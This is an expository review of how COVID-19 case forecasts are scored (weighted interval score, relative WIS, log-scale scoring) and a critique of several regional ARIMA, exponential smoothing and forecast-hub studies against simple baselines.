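A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. For example, a forecast might have a median of 1,000 new cases and one 80 percent interval, from 800 to 1,300. If the outcome is 1,100, the absolute error is 100 and the interval score is the interval's width, 500. The WIS is (½ × 100 + 0.1 × 500) / 1.5, or about 67. If the outcome is 1,500, the absolute error is 500, and the interval score includes a penalty because the outcome is 200 cases above the interval, so it is 500 + 10 × 200 = 2,500. The WIS is then (½ × 500 + 0.1 × 2,500) / 1.5, or about 333.

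Other intervals around the same median would have scored as follows.

| 80 percent interval | Outcome 1,100 | Outcome 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,300 | 67 | 333 |
| 950 to 1,050 | 73 | 473 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 367 | 500 |
| 1,000 to 1,000 | 100 | 500 |

The interval from 0 to 5,000 contains both outcomes, but no other forecast in the table has a worse score for either one. The last row is a point forecast with no uncertainty. The WIS of such a forecast always equals its absolute error, so in the study of Germany and Poland, Bracher and colleagues could compare the MAE of teams that gave only point forecasts with the WIS of the others.

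A forecast can also have a poor weighted interval score (WIS) when its interval contains the outcome. The very wide 90 percent interval in Petropoulos and Makridakis's first forecast contained the outcome of just under 43,000, so it counts as a success for coverage. But if the point forecast is treated as the median, the WIS is about 72,000, well above the outcome.

The WIS is the sum of penalties for interval width, forecasting too few cases and forecasting too many. When the interval is 800 to 1,300 and the outcome is 1,500, width contributes 33 of the 333 points and forecasting too few cases contributes the other 300, so a narrower interval would barely improve the score.

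A full forecast has several prediction intervals. The American hub used 11 for deaths but three for cases (50, 80 and 95 percent), according to Lopez and colleagues. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score, an established measure of the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome.

The logarithmic score, which earlier influenza forecasting contests used, is an alternative to the WIS. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, regardless of how far the forecast was from that outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast F with a mean of 60 and a narrower forecast G with a mean of 80, when the outcome is 190. F has the better logarithmic score because it gives slightly more probability to 190, but G has the better WIS because its predicted counts are closer to 190. *Correction*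 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), a note that fixes two figures in the example, gives a WIS of 88.9 for G and 105.3 for F.

If the numbers are hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the worst 5 percent of outcomes would have 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Both are far too few, but G is more useful. The logarithmic score makes more sense when a single badly wrong forecast would do great harm.

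### Relative WIS

Like MAE, WIS is measured in cases and tends to rise with case counts. Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by a baseline's, so 0.8 means 20 percent less error than the baseline.

Dividing a team's average weighted interval score (WIS) by the baseline's would be unfair when teams skip weeks. Suppose the baseline averages a WIS of 50 over ten quiet weeks and 500 over ten surge weeks, or 275 overall. A team that forecast only the quiet weeks and averaged 40 would seem to have 85 percent less error than the baseline, although it has only 20 percent less on the weeks that both forecast.

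*The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes how the hubs solve this with pairwise comparisons. For each pair of models, the evaluator divides one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made. Each model's result is the geometric mean of its ratios against all the others. The evaluator then divides every result by the baseline's, so the baseline has a value of 1. Because the calculation uses all the models, adding or removing one can slightly change another's relative WIS.

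Relative WIS also depends on the baseline. *EpiFlow* uses an ARIMA model as its baseline, so a relative WIS of 0.9 means 10 percent less error than ARIMA. In the American hub, the same score means 10 percent less error than repeating last week's count.

A model can have a good relative WIS but poor coverage. In the evaluation of American death forecasts, one model's 95 percent intervals contained only 52 percent of outcomes, compared with 88 percent for the baseline, but its relative WIS was 0.75 because its predictions were close to the outcomes. A planner concerned about the worst case would have reason to distrust that model's upper limits despite its better score.

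### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Relative WIS adjusts for missing forecasts, but it still starts from averages in which large countries and peak weeks count most. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating the WIS. (This is different from the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of a probability.)

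On the logarithmic scale, a forecast with a median of 1,000 and an interval from 800 to 1,300 scores 0.064 if the outcome is 1,100. If every number is ten times larger, the ordinary WIS rises from 67 to 667, but the logarithmic score is still 0.064. The logarithmic score measures relative error and, unlike MAPE, penalizes a forecast of half the outcome as much as a forecast of twice the outcome.

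The logarithmic scale also suits the way epidemics grow. Suppose a region has 1,000 new cases a day, and this number grows at a continuous rate of 10 percent a day for two weeks, to 4,055. A forecaster who assumed 5 percent would predict 2,014 and miss by 2,041. One who assumed 15 percent would predict 8,166 and miss by 4,111. Both growth rates were off by 5 percentage points, but the second forecast has about twice the absolute error. On the logarithmic scale, both errors are 0.7, which is the error in the daily rate times 14 days.

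A third argument is that each forecast should count about equally, so that a model's average score reflects all the places and weeks it covered. In forecasts for 32 European countries between March 2021 and December 2022, Bosse and colleagues found that the ordinary WIS rose almost in proportion to the predicted number of cases. After they took logarithms, the expected score for a forecast of 10 cases was only about twice that for a forecast of 100,000.

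Switching from the natural to the logarithmic scale had little effect on which model did best on any single forecast, but it noticeably changed the average rankings because it gave more weight to different weeks. On the natural scale, models received the largest penalties for predicting further growth when cases had already peaked. On the logarithmic scale, they were penalized much more for failing to predict a new wave while cases were still low. One model that tended to overshoot moved up the rankings for cases. The hub's baseline moved down, while the hub's combined forecast stayed in first place.

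The baseline's fall shows a weakness of the method. Some of its intervals reached down to zero, which has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number before taking logarithms. But an interval from 0 to 1,000 is still ten times as wide on the log scale as one from 500 to 1,000. A model's relative WIS can therefore improve just because the baseline's score got worse. Adding a larger number, such as 10, reduces the problem and gives less weight to places with very few cases.

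Taking the logarithm of the finished WIS, instead of the forecasts and outcomes, gives a score that is no longer proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the forecast that scored best this way had about 10 percent too little spread. Lopez and colleagues took logarithms of the finished scores to make their calculations more stable when they compared models by epidemic phase, so that comparison may slightly favour overconfident models.

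A planner who needs absolute numbers has good reason to keep the natural scale. When dividing a fixed supply of tests or contact tracers between regions, a miss of 5,000 cases in a city matters more than a miss of 50 in a rural county, even if both are 50 percent errors. Bracher and colleagues make this case with deaths, arguing that forecasting 200 when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Armstrong and Collopy likewise consider relative errors a poor guide for managers, because halving an error from 10 to 5 counts as much as halving it from 40 to 20.

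The logarithmic scale is better for readers who want early warning of a new wave or want to know whether a method forecasts growth well in general. Bosse and colleagues recommend using it alongside the natural scale, and reporting both takes almost no extra work.

*When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes a score that depends on a threshold, which the evaluator sets to reflect how the forecast will be used. This could bring the score closer to what a hospital needs, but the evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the results, since a different threshold could favour a different model.

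## ARIMA forecasts for countries, provinces and world regions

Researchers who forecast many regions can fit a separate model to each, pool information across regions, or adjust the forecasts so that the provincial figures add up to the national one. Most regional ARIMA studies of COVID-19 fitted separate models. A few pooled information, with mixed success, and hardly any checked whether their provincial forecasts added up to the national one.

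### Sharing information and adding up

Fitting a separate model to each epidemic allows for different patterns, but where data are scarce the model will often fit noise. Suppose a province has reported cases for only ten days, and its estimated growth is 15 percent a day, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. In the country's other provinces, growth averages 8 percent a day, with a standard deviation of 3 points between provinces. A forecaster can combine the two figures by weighting each by the inverse of its variance, a method called partial pooling. The province's own estimate then gets a weight of (1/25)/(1/25 + 1/9) = 0.26, and the combined estimate is 9.9 percent. At that rate, cases multiply by 3.7 over two weeks, compared with 7.1 at 15 percent. As the province's series gets longer, the standard error of its own estimate shrinks and that estimate gets more weight.

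Pooling helps only if the regions are comparable. Our World in Data (2025) warns alongside its case counts that case detection, definitions, testing strategies and reporting delays differ between countries. A jump caused by a new case definition in one country could therefore affect its neighbours' forecasts.

Separate forecasts for a country and its provinces also tend not to add up. Suppose three models forecast 500 new cases in one province, 300 in another and 1,000 in the country that the two make up. The provincial forecasts total only 800. The forecaster could use 800 for the country, or split 1,000 between the provinces in proportion (625 and 375). A better method, called reconciliation, spreads the gap of 200 over all three forecasts in proportion to the variance of their errors. If their past errors are independent and have standard deviations of 100, 50 and 100, the variances are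 10,000, 2,500 and 10,000, and the adjusted forecasts are 589, 322 and 911.

Prediction intervals are harder to add up than point forecasts. The error in the sum of the two provinces has a standard deviation of 112 if their errors are independent and 150 if they always move together. A new variant or a national holiday affects both provinces at once, so treating their errors as independent makes the country's interval too narrow.

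### ARIMA orders from a polynomial

In *Forecasting of COVID19 per regions using ARIMA models and polynomial functions*, Hernandez-Matamoros, Fujita and colleagues (2020) forecast the cumulative counts of 145 countries in six regions, which correspond to continents. Unusually, countries in the same region shared a rule for choosing the orders p, d and q.

The study first modelled each country separately. Canada's series runs for 91 days, from its first case on 26 January 2020 to 25 April. The study fitted ARIMA models of various orders to the first 90 percent of the series and kept the orders with the lowest RMSE on the last 10 percent, about nine days.

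That gave them a list of orders for each region, with one row per country (13 for North America). They derived an input t from each country's population and its cases per million people on 25 April, then fitted three polynomials in t to the region's rows, one each for p, d and q. The calculation is the same as fitting a polynomial to case counts, except that the curve is fitted to the orders of different countries instead of the counts on successive days.

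To test the rule, they put Canada's figures for 11 May into the North American polynomials and got new values of p, d and q. They used these values to forecast the case count from 12 to 28 May, then compared the forecast with the actual count. They did the same for the other countries, using the polynomials for each country's region.

The project was better than most regional studies in some respects. It included many countries too small to attract their own forecasters. The final comparison used counts from after the polynomials were fitted, so nobody could have tuned the rule to them. Hernandez-Matamoros and colleagues also said plainly that the errors grew at this stage, and they advised anyone who wanted a current forecast to rebuild the models with new data.

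### Which stage the errors describe

The abstract gives an average RMSE of 144.81 for "the proposal". The text gives 640.61 for North America, the highest of the six regions. Readers could easily mistake these numbers for the errors of the polynomial rule.

The North American figure belongs to the first stage. Hernandez-Matamoros and colleagues report it when they discuss the separate country models, which they tested on the last 10 percent of each series. They discuss the regional rule afterwards and say that the errors grew.

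The abstract gives no stage for the average of 144.81, but its size also points to the first stage. Across 145 countries, that average implies a total error of about 21,000. According to *Forecasting the Spreading of COVID-19 across Nine Countries*, the United States averaged about 24,700 new cases a day between 10 March and 10 July 2020. If a forecast got that daily number wrong by 5 percent, its cumulative error would grow by 1,235 cases a day, and its RMSE over the 17 days from 12 to 28 May would be about 12,700, or 60 percent of the total for all 145 countries. An average of 144.81 is therefore hard to believe for the second stage, particularly when Brazil's epidemic was accelerating, but plausible for forecasts a few days ahead with orders chosen to suit those days.

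The published headline error therefore probably does not measure the paper's proposed method. It also underestimates the error on new data, even for the separate models, because the same days were used to choose the orders and to measure the error. Some countries had very few such days. A country with its first case on 16 March had 41 days of data by 25 April, so its orders were chosen using only the last four.

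Hernandez-Matamoros and colleagues attribute the growth in errors to the 17 days between building the models and forecasting, when quarantines and stay-at-home campaigns changed the epidemics. They may be right, but the models' orders changed at the same time, from the best ones for each country to the ones from the polynomials, and either change could have made the forecasts worse. A researcher could separate the two effects by forecasting each country from 11 May with its own April orders, with the orders from the polynomials, and with a baseline that repeats the latest daily increase. This comparison would take an afternoon, and without it there is no evidence that the orders from the polynomials helped.

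### Why orders are the wrong thing to pool

The orders p, d and q are labels for types of model, but a polynomial treats them as quantities, so that 2 lies halfway between 1 and 3. An ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = 0.3 makes almost the same forecasts as an ARIMA(2,1,0) with coefficients 0.3 and −0.09, so two countries with practically identical epidemics could easily be assigned these different orders. The midpoint between them, ARIMA(1,1,½), is not a valid model.

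Two countries can also have ARIMA models of the same order but very different forecasts. For example, in an ARIMA(1,1,0), a coefficient of 0.5 makes forecast new cases halve every day, while a coefficient of 0.99 makes them fall by only 1% a day.

Rounding harms the forecasts most when it is applied to d. If the polynomial gives 1.4 for one country and 1.6 for its neighbour, these round to 1 and 2. The first country's forecast then levels off, while the second's rises in a straight line (assuming neither model has a constant). In the earlier example with four daily counts, the two forecasts reached 3,727 and 5,760 cases after two weeks.

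The polynomials are also fitted to few data points. A polynomial of high enough degree would closely fit even meaningless orders for the 13 North American countries. Because cases per million rise as an epidemic goes on, each country moves along the curve between April and May, sometimes beyond the range the curve was fitted to. A curve through a few ARIMA orders can't support the paper's main conclusion that the behaviour of COVID-19 in a region is related to population.

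The comparison with earlier work has a different flaw. Hernandez-Matamoros and colleagues compared their average RMSE with that of a study covering only Italy, Spain and Turkey. Their model did better for Italy and worse for the other two, but they cite their lower average over 145 countries as an advantage. A method whose error is always 1 percent of the cumulative count would have an average RMSE of 2,000 across three countries with 200,000 cases each. Adding 142 countries with 1,000 cases each would lower that average to 51, although the method would be no better.

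### Borrowing from neighbours

Sharing coefficients and growth rates makes more sense than sharing orders. In *Estimating COVID-19 cases in Makkah region of Saudi Arabia*, Awwad, Mohamoud and Abonazel (2021) shared coefficients between Jeddah, Makkah and Taif, three cities on the pilgrimage route. They used daily new cases from 31 May to 11 October 2020, starting three days after a national curfew ended.

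The space-time ARIMA model (STARIMA) of Awwad and colleagues lets a city's forecast respond to recent errors in that city and its neighbours. The researcher has to specify which cities are neighbours. Makkah lies between Jeddah and Taif, so it is the only neighbour of each, and they each get half the weight when the model averages Makkah's neighbours. Awwad and colleagues took logarithms and differenced once, so the model describes daily growth. The cities share three coefficients: −0.10 for a city's own growth the day before (not distinguishable from zero), −0.48 for its own last error, and 0.20 for its neighbours' last error. If the signs follow the usual convention of R, the software they used, a count in Makkah 10 percent above the forecast raises the next day's forecast for Jeddah by about 2 percent.

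The paper reports that STARIMA had an RMSE 37 to 41 percent lower than separate ARIMA models in the three cities, and attributes this to the information about neighbours. Its tables contradict that explanation, because a version of STARIMA with no neighbour term did nearly as well. In Jeddah, that version had an RMSE of 0.227, compared with 0.221 for the full model and 0.369 for the separate ARIMA model.

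Without the neighbour term, STARIMA is an ARIMA(0,1,1) with one coefficient for all three cities. The separate model for Jeddah was also an ARIMA(0,1,1), but its coefficient was fitted to Jeddah alone. The shared coefficient's 38 percent lead over the tailored one cannot be real, because all these errors were measured on the data used for fitting. More likely, the two programs measured errors on different scales, perhaps because one of them standardised the data first. A change of scale would also explain why the ratio of the errors is close to 0.6 in every city. Adding only the neighbour term lowered the RMSE by 1.7 percent in Makkah and 0.5 percent in Taif but raised it by 2.6 percent in Jeddah. Whether it would improve a forecast is unknown.

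In *Forecasting COVID-19 Case Trends Using SARIMA Models during the Third Wave*, Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022) forecast Malaysia's daily cases for 28 days from 6 September 2021 with a seasonal ARIMA(1,2,1)(2,0,0)₇ model. Their extra predictor is the same day's case count in Selangor, the state with the most cases, so a forecast for 3 October needs Selangor's count for that day. This hardly matters here, because the predictor's coefficient is only −0.001 and a model without it fits almost equally well.

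The forecast was fairly accurate. The actual seven-day average stayed within the 95 percent interval throughout and was within 25 percent of the forecast on 25 of the 28 days. The forecast was mostly too high, but it correctly predicted a decline. Daily cases fell by well over a third in those weeks, so repeating the last value would have ended up much further off. However, the fall had begun before the forecast origin, so any model that extended the trend would have looked accurate. Tan and colleagues also downloaded their data in November, after the forecast period had ended.

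Tan and colleagues' explanation of why their model worked is less convincing. They smoothed the counts with a seven-day average before fitting, which cut the RMSE from 525 to 74, mainly because a smooth series is easier to match. Smoothing also creates what looks like a weekly pattern. The daily change in a seven-day average is today's count minus the count a week ago, divided by seven, so an unusually high count raises the average that day and lowers it by the same amount a week later. If daily counts scatter at random around a trend, this effect alone gives seasonal coefficients of about −0.67 and −0.33, close to the −0.71 and −0.37 they estimated. The model's weekly component therefore probably reflects mostly the smoothing.

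They also report that the residuals passed the Ljung-Box test, with Q = 52.6 at 18 lags. But subtracting the model's four coefficients leaves 14 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value far below 0.001, so the residuals clearly fail the test. They also call their RMSE of 73.4 better than the 89.5 from Hernandez-Matamoros and colleagues, but the two aren't comparable because theirs is for a smoothed series of new cases in Malaysia and the other is for an unsmoothed cumulative count.

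### A neural network that matches regions

A forecast for one region can also use other regions' history more directly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models*, compared a seasonal ARIMA model with two others on daily cases and deaths in California, New York, Texas, Minnesota and Hawaii. One was a mechanistic model that divides people into seven groups, including the hospitalised and the critically ill. The other was ACTS, a neural network that looks for similar episodes in other places.

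ACTS first removes the long-term trend from each region's series and rescales the remainder so that large and small states are comparable. It then measures how similar the target region's most recent stretch is to earlier stretches in every region. The forecast extends the target's own trend and adds a weighted average of what followed those earlier stretches, with the most similar ones weighted most heavily. For example, if Minnesota's curve now looks like New York's did in an earlier month, what happened next in New York shapes Minnesota's forecast. The method needs a past episode that resembles the present one, and it had only about a year of data to search.

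Zhao and colleagues changed the model type, the model settings and the length of the training data one at a time to find which affects accuracy most. They measured the improvement in a rescaled accuracy score.

| What they changed | Cases, 7 days ahead | Cases, 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 27% | 28% |
| Length of training data | 22% | 16% |
| Settings within the model | 16% | 10% |

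The type of model also made the most difference for deaths, and the order was the same on six other error measures. The mechanistic model served as the reference point because its overall performance was in the middle of the three. Seasonal ARIMA was therefore either first or last overall. The results show how much the choice of model mattered, but not which model a forecaster should choose.

Each horizon had a single test window, the last 7 or 28 days before 15 May 2021. Zhao and colleagues searched up to 3,750 combinations of ARIMA orders for the best settings and measured the gains on the test days themselves. The percentages therefore show what a forecaster could have gained by knowing the best choice in advance, and a forecaster in April 2021 would have gained less. They also observe that the decisions with the largest potential gains carry the most risk. This is partly true by definition,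 since the gap between the best and worst options can never be smaller than the gap between the best option and the reference.

### Separate models for nine countries

*Forecasting the Spreading of COVID-19 across Nine Countries* is a typical study with separate models. Its MAPEs, between 1.4 and 4.7 percent, measure how closely each model fitted the cumulative count one day ahead from 10 March to 10 July 2020. The study also includes forecasts for the following two weeks but does not compare them with the outcomes. The rounded outcomes for four of the countries are below.

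| Country and model | Forecast for 24 July | 95 percent interval | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, ARIMA(0,2,0) | 1,165,000 | 1,124,000 to 1,205,000 | 1,288,000 |
| Romania, ARIMA(3,2,2) | 38,700 | 36,700 to 40,600 | 42,400 |
| United States, ARIMA(1,1,0) | 3,906,000 | 3,505,000 to 4,307,000 | 3,940,000 |
| Brazil, ARIMA(0,2,1) | 2,241,000 | 2,116,000 to 2,366,000 | 2,230,000 |

The forecasts for the United States and Brazil were within 1 percent of the actual counts because daily cases in both countries stayed roughly level for those two weeks. India's model added 26,506 cases every day, the number reported on 10 July, while actual daily cases nearly doubled. The forecast missed about a quarter of India's new cases, and the actual count ended more than 80,000 above the forecast's upper limit. Romania had the lowest MAPE of the nine countries, 1.4 percent, but its forecast missed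 a third of the new cases.

India's model was a poor choice even on the data used to fit it. Of the five candidates listed for India, it had the lowest MAPE but the highest RMSE and MAE. MAPE gives a miss of 3 cases in March, when India's total was 50, the same weight as a miss of almost 48,000 in July. Choosing by MAPE therefore favoured the model that best matched the first few weeks, which were the least relevant to late July.

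For Moldova, the estimated standard error of one coefficient is more than 60 times the coefficient itself, and the p-values are about 0.99, although the text describes all the terms as significant. Serbia's estimates are not much better. Results like these usually mean that the autoregressive and moving-average terms cancel each other out and a simpler model would fit about as well. Bulgaria's model has d = 0, which normally makes a forecast return to an average, but its autoregressive coefficient is 1.028. Because this is above 1, the forecast grows without limit, by 2.8 percent a day. That rate was about right for Bulgaria in July 2020, but by the end of the year it would have produced about 790,000 cases.

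### Continents in late 2020

Larger regions have smoother counts, which ought to suit ARIMA. Lei (2025), in *A comprehensive statistical analysis of COVID-19 trends*, forecast cumulative cases by continent through early 2021. Actual counts in Asia and the Americas stayed within the prediction intervals. Africa's count rose to the edge of its interval at the end of 2020. Europe's far exceeded the forecast during a surge in late 2020 that Lei attributes to the Alpha variant.

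The same thing happened in the United States. Lei made four 13-week forecasts for the country, and the first, from 27 September to 27 December 2020, was the least accurate. The country was adding roughly 300,000 cases a week in late September, but it added about a million in the week from 8 to 15 November, when the total in Lei's data rose from 9.92 million to 10.93 million.

Lei suspected that the automatic choice of orders was partly to blame. The auto.arima function had chosen ARIMA(1,2,0) for the United States, so Lei kept d at 2 and tried other values of p and q, comparing their one-week-ahead errors in a rolling window. ARIMA(2,2,2) had the lowest RMSE, at 22,949, which was 17 percent below the 27,648 for ARIMA(1,2,0). The comparison period seems to have run to 27 December, so the surge itself influenced the choice of model. The 13-week forecast from ARIMA(2,2,2) was slightly closer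 to the outcome but still badly wrong.

A better ARIMA order could not have fixed this shortfall. Both models difference the cumulative count twice, so without a constant their forecasts settle into a straight line, and no straight line fitted to September's data would have reached the December total. Testing one week ahead selects the model that best predicts the next week, but that model's forecast may not have the right shape over 13 weeks.

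Lei's regions also overlap. One forecast is for the Americas and another is for the Americas without Canada, the United States and Mexico. Subtracting the second from the first gives an implied forecast for those three countries. This could be checked against a direct forecast, but the method does not ensure that the two agree.

### Italy and its regions

Perone (2020), in *An ARIMA model to forecast the spread and the final size*, fitted separate models to daily new cases in Italy and in five of its regions, using data from 20 February to 4 April 2020. He forecast that new cases in the country would fall close to zero by about 12 May and that the epidemic would end with a total of 194,000 to 206,000 cases.

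Italy's total case count passed 206,000 on 1 May and reached about 233,000 by the end of the month. On 12 May the country was still reporting roughly a thousand new cases a day. Perone had correctly called his estimate a rough guide that needed updating.

Perone's forecast for Italy failed because of its shape. It came from an ARIMA(4,2,2) model of new cases, which differences the data twice, so the forecast soon becomes a straight line. If new cases are falling, the line must reach zero, and Perone took the date when it did as the end of the epidemic. A line that falls from 4,000 cases a day to zero over 38 days adds 76,000 cases to the 124,600 Italy already had, for a total of about 200,000, the middle of his range. Real epidemics tend to decline by a steady percentage, so the daily drop in cases shrinks over time. If new cases had started at 4,000 and fallen by 3 percent a day, the total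 at the end of May would have been about 234,000, almost exactly what happened, though the 3 percent was chosen with hindsight.

His unit-root tests indicated that Tuscany's series was stationary without differencing and the others were stationary after one round, so none needed a second. He chose d together with p and q by the lowest AIC and MAE, although AIC is not valid for comparing models with different d.

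The regional forecasts had errors in both directions:

| Region | Cases on 4 April | Forecast final total | Reported by end of May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 49,118 | 77,000 to 80,000 | 89,000 |
| Emilia-Romagna | 16,540 | 32,600 to 33,400 | 27,800 |
| Veneto | 10,824 | 15,300 to 16,000 | 19,200 |
| Tuscany | 5,671 | 14,400 to 15,200 | 10,100 |
| Marche | 4,341 | 6,300 to 7,100 | 6,700 |
| Sum of the five | 86,494 | 145,600 to 151,700 | 152,800 |

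Only the forecast for Marche was right, and that took some help. The best model for Marche had new cases near zero after 12 days, on 16 April. Perone thought this too optimistic and averaged it with the second-best model to get 40 days, which means that the second-best model must have given 68 days, or 11 June. Two models that fitted the same 45 days about equally well disagreed by eight weeks about when the epidemic would end. (His table lists 40 days but keeps the date of 16 April.)

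The forecast total for the five regions was nearly perfect because the forecasts for Emilia-Romagna and Tuscany were too high by about as much as those for Lombardy and Veneto were too low. Errors often cancel like this when separate forecasts are added up, but a new wave across the whole country would push them all in the same direction.

The national forecast was still much too low because it implied too little growth in the regions that Perone did not model. Subtracting his five regional forecasts from his national one leaves about 48,000 to 54,000 cases for the rest of Italy. Those regions already had 38,000, so the forecasts together implied growth of 27 to 42 percent there, compared with about 70 percent in the five regions he modelled. Nothing in the data suggested such a difference. He left out Piedmont, the largest of the missing regions with 11,709 cases, because of an outlier in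 its count on 4 April. Cases in the rest of Italy went on to more than double, to about 80,000. Modelling those regions together, or just doing the subtraction, would have exposed the inconsistency on the day he made the forecast.

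## Forecasts published in real time and scored against baselines

Researchers made most regional ARIMA forecasts from a single forecast origin and seldom compared them with a baseline. Better evidence comes from forecasters who published on a fixed schedule before the counts were known, and from forecast hubs, which collected forecasts from many teams and scored them on the same weeks.

### Twelve rounds of exponential smoothing

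Petropoulos and Makridakis kept posting forecasts after their first on 31 January 2020, and wrote up the results with Neophytos Stylianou. The three describe the work as a live exercise. It ran for twelve ten-day rounds, the last ending on 30 May, and each round used ten more observations of the worldwide case count than the one before. They also forecast deaths, but produced the first seven rounds of those forecasts retrospectively, so only the case forecasts were made in real time throughout.

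Their model is exponential smoothing with a multiplicative trend. It has a level l, which is the current estimate of the count, and a growth factor b, which is 1.2 if the count grows by 20 percent a day. The forecast h days ahead is l × b^h. When a new count arrives, the forecaster calculates the relative error e, the amount by which the count exceeded the forecast divided by the forecast, and updates both numbers:

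new l = l × b × (1 + αe)

new b = b × (1 + βe)

The smoothing parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1 and determine how strongly one error changes the level and the growth factor. Software estimates them from the data.

The region in the earlier example, with cumulative counts of 1,000, 1,200, 1,440 and 1,728, has a level of 1,728 and a growth factor of 1.2, so its forecast for the next day is 2,074. If the region instead reports 1,900, which is 8.4 percent lower, then with α = 0.8 and β = 0.3 the level becomes 1,935 and the growth factor 1.17. The forecast for ten days after that report falls by 28 percent, from about 12,840 to 9,290.

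Exponential smoothing with an additive trend, like the model for Chile, produces a straight-line forecast. With a multiplicative trend, the forecast continues the latest percentage growth without limit, roughly as an ARIMA(0,2,2) model of the logarithms would. According to *COVID-19: Forecasting confirmed cases and deaths with a simple time-series model* (2020), most statistical packages exclude multiplicative trends by default because the forecasts explode. Petropoulos and colleagues chose one because epidemics grow exponentially, and a ten-day horizon limits how far the forecasts can overshoot.

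The table shows where the case forecasts went wrong, with the explanations that Petropoulos and colleagues gave.

| Rounds | Dates forecast | Error | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 February | Large, too high | Cases in China declined |
| 4 and 5 | 2 to 21 March | Large, too low | The virus spread to other countries |
| 7 and 8 | 1 to 20 April | Large, too high | Lockdowns |
| 9 to 12 | 21 April to 30 May | Under 3 percent | |

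In the remaining rounds the error was below 10 percent. All these percentages are relative to the cumulative count, which makes the later forecasts look more accurate than they were. In round 11 the model forecast growth of 24 percent, about a million cases in ten days. An error of 3 percent in the cumulative count would then be an error of about 15 percent in new cases. Petropoulos and colleagues also calculated errors as a share of new cases, which few of the ARIMA studies did.

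A simple baseline that repeats the previous ten days' increase would also have done well by then. The world had reported roughly 4.1 million cases by 10 May and 5 million by 20 May, so this baseline gives 5.9 million for 30 May, within about 3 percent of the actual total of just over 6 million. Petropoulos and colleagues compared their model with other published forecasts but not with such a baseline. For American deaths, their model's average errors one, two and four days ahead were 4.4, 8.1 and 16.3 percent, against 4.9, 8.8 and 14.0 percent for a trend method from Oxford. The forecasts covered slightly different dates, so the comparison shows only that the two methods were about equally accurate.

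### Intervals that were too wide

The 50 percent prediction intervals were much too wide. They contained the outcome in eleven of twelve rounds, missing only the first. Correct intervals would contain it about half of the time. If the intervals had been correct and the rounds independent, the chance of eleven or more hits would have been about 0.3 percent.

Petropoulos and colleagues widened the prediction intervals further after round seven by raising the minimum values of the smoothing parameters, because very low values can produce narrow intervals. Six of the seven outcomes by then had fallen inside the 50 percent interval, so this coverage did not justify widening them.

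On 21 May, with 5 million cases reported, the model gave a 5 percent chance that the total would pass 15 million within ten days. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that this may look excessive, but point out that cases had grown by a factor of 2.4 or more in three of the previous eleven rounds. Those three rounds were all in February and March, however. Tripling in ten days would have required growth of almost 12 percent a day, and in mid-May cases were growing by about 2 percent a day. The model estimates a single error variance from the whole series, so the erratic counts of the first weeks probably still widened the prediction intervals in late May.

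Their main defence is that preparing for too many cases does less harm than preparing for too few, so they would rather overstate the uncertainty. A planner who agrees can still prepare for a bad outcome by using the upper end of a correct 90 percent interval. If the 50 percent interval contains nearly all the observed counts, planners can't tell from its label how bad an outcome to prepare for.

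Petropoulos and colleagues also argue that a forecast that proves too high can still be useful. The forecast shows what would happen if the current pattern continued, so a lower outcome suggests that lockdowns are working. This seems reasonable for April 2020, when much of the world did lock down. But if every forecast that is too high is evidence of successful policy, none can count against the model, which forecast too many cases in nine of the twelve rounds. This interpretation also misled them. Around the end of April, they took three successive forecasts that were too high as a hopeful sign that the world was reaching a plateau, but the world reported more new cases in May than in April.

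### The German and Polish hub

Bracher and colleagues' study of Germany and Poland included 14 forecasting methods from 13 independent teams and three baselines. The exponential smoothing baseline came from the same R package that Petropoulos and Makridakis used. It was probably also the same model, although in the article itself Bracher and colleagues specify only multiplicative errors and no seasonality, not the type of trend. They scored forecasts of weekly new cases, which are harder to predict than the cumulative count that Petropoulos and Makridakis used.

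The table gives the average WIS for weekly new cases from October to December 2020.

| Forecast | Germany, 1 week | Germany, 2 weeks | Poland, 1 week | Poland, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 12,998 | 25,543 | 18,119 | 35,107 |
| Exponential smoothing | 11,014 | 28,625 | 14,100 | 37,980 |
| Latest growth continued | 10,522 | 26,195 | 11,917 | 34,212 |
| Median of the teams' forecasts | 8,094 | 25,017 | 8,862 | 24,620 |

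One week ahead, exponential smoothing was 15 percent better than repeating the last value in Germany and 22 percent better in Poland. Two weeks ahead, it was 12 percent worse in Germany and 8 percent worse in Poland. Simply continuing the latest growth did better than exponential smoothing in every column, so smoothing added no accuracy over this period.

The point forecasts compared less well with the baseline than these scores do. Two weeks ahead in Germany, exponential smoothing had an average absolute error of 44,481 cases, 36 percent larger than the last value's 32,690. The gap in WIS is smaller because the model's intervals were wide enough to contain most of the outcomes. Across both countries and both horizons, its 50 percent intervals contained 19 of 38 outcomes and its 95 percent intervals contained 36 of 38. This coverage almost exactly matches the nominal levels, although 38 overlapping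 forecasts from a single autumn are weak evidence. Most of the teams' intervals were too narrow.

The hub's short horizon favoured models that used daily data. The forecast weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday, and teams could use data up to Monday, so a model fitted to daily counts already included two of the seven days in a "one week ahead" forecast. This probably helped the best statistical entry, from a team at the Swiss Data Science Center, which removed the weekly pattern from the daily counts, smoothed them and extended the trend. Its average error was 10,963 cases in Germany, 41 percent below that of the last-value forecast, and 7,633 in Poland, 73 percent below. No other point forecast for Poland was more accurate, including those from the mechanistic models. The Swiss team forecast only one week ahead, so its method was not tested at longer horizons, which are harder to forecast.

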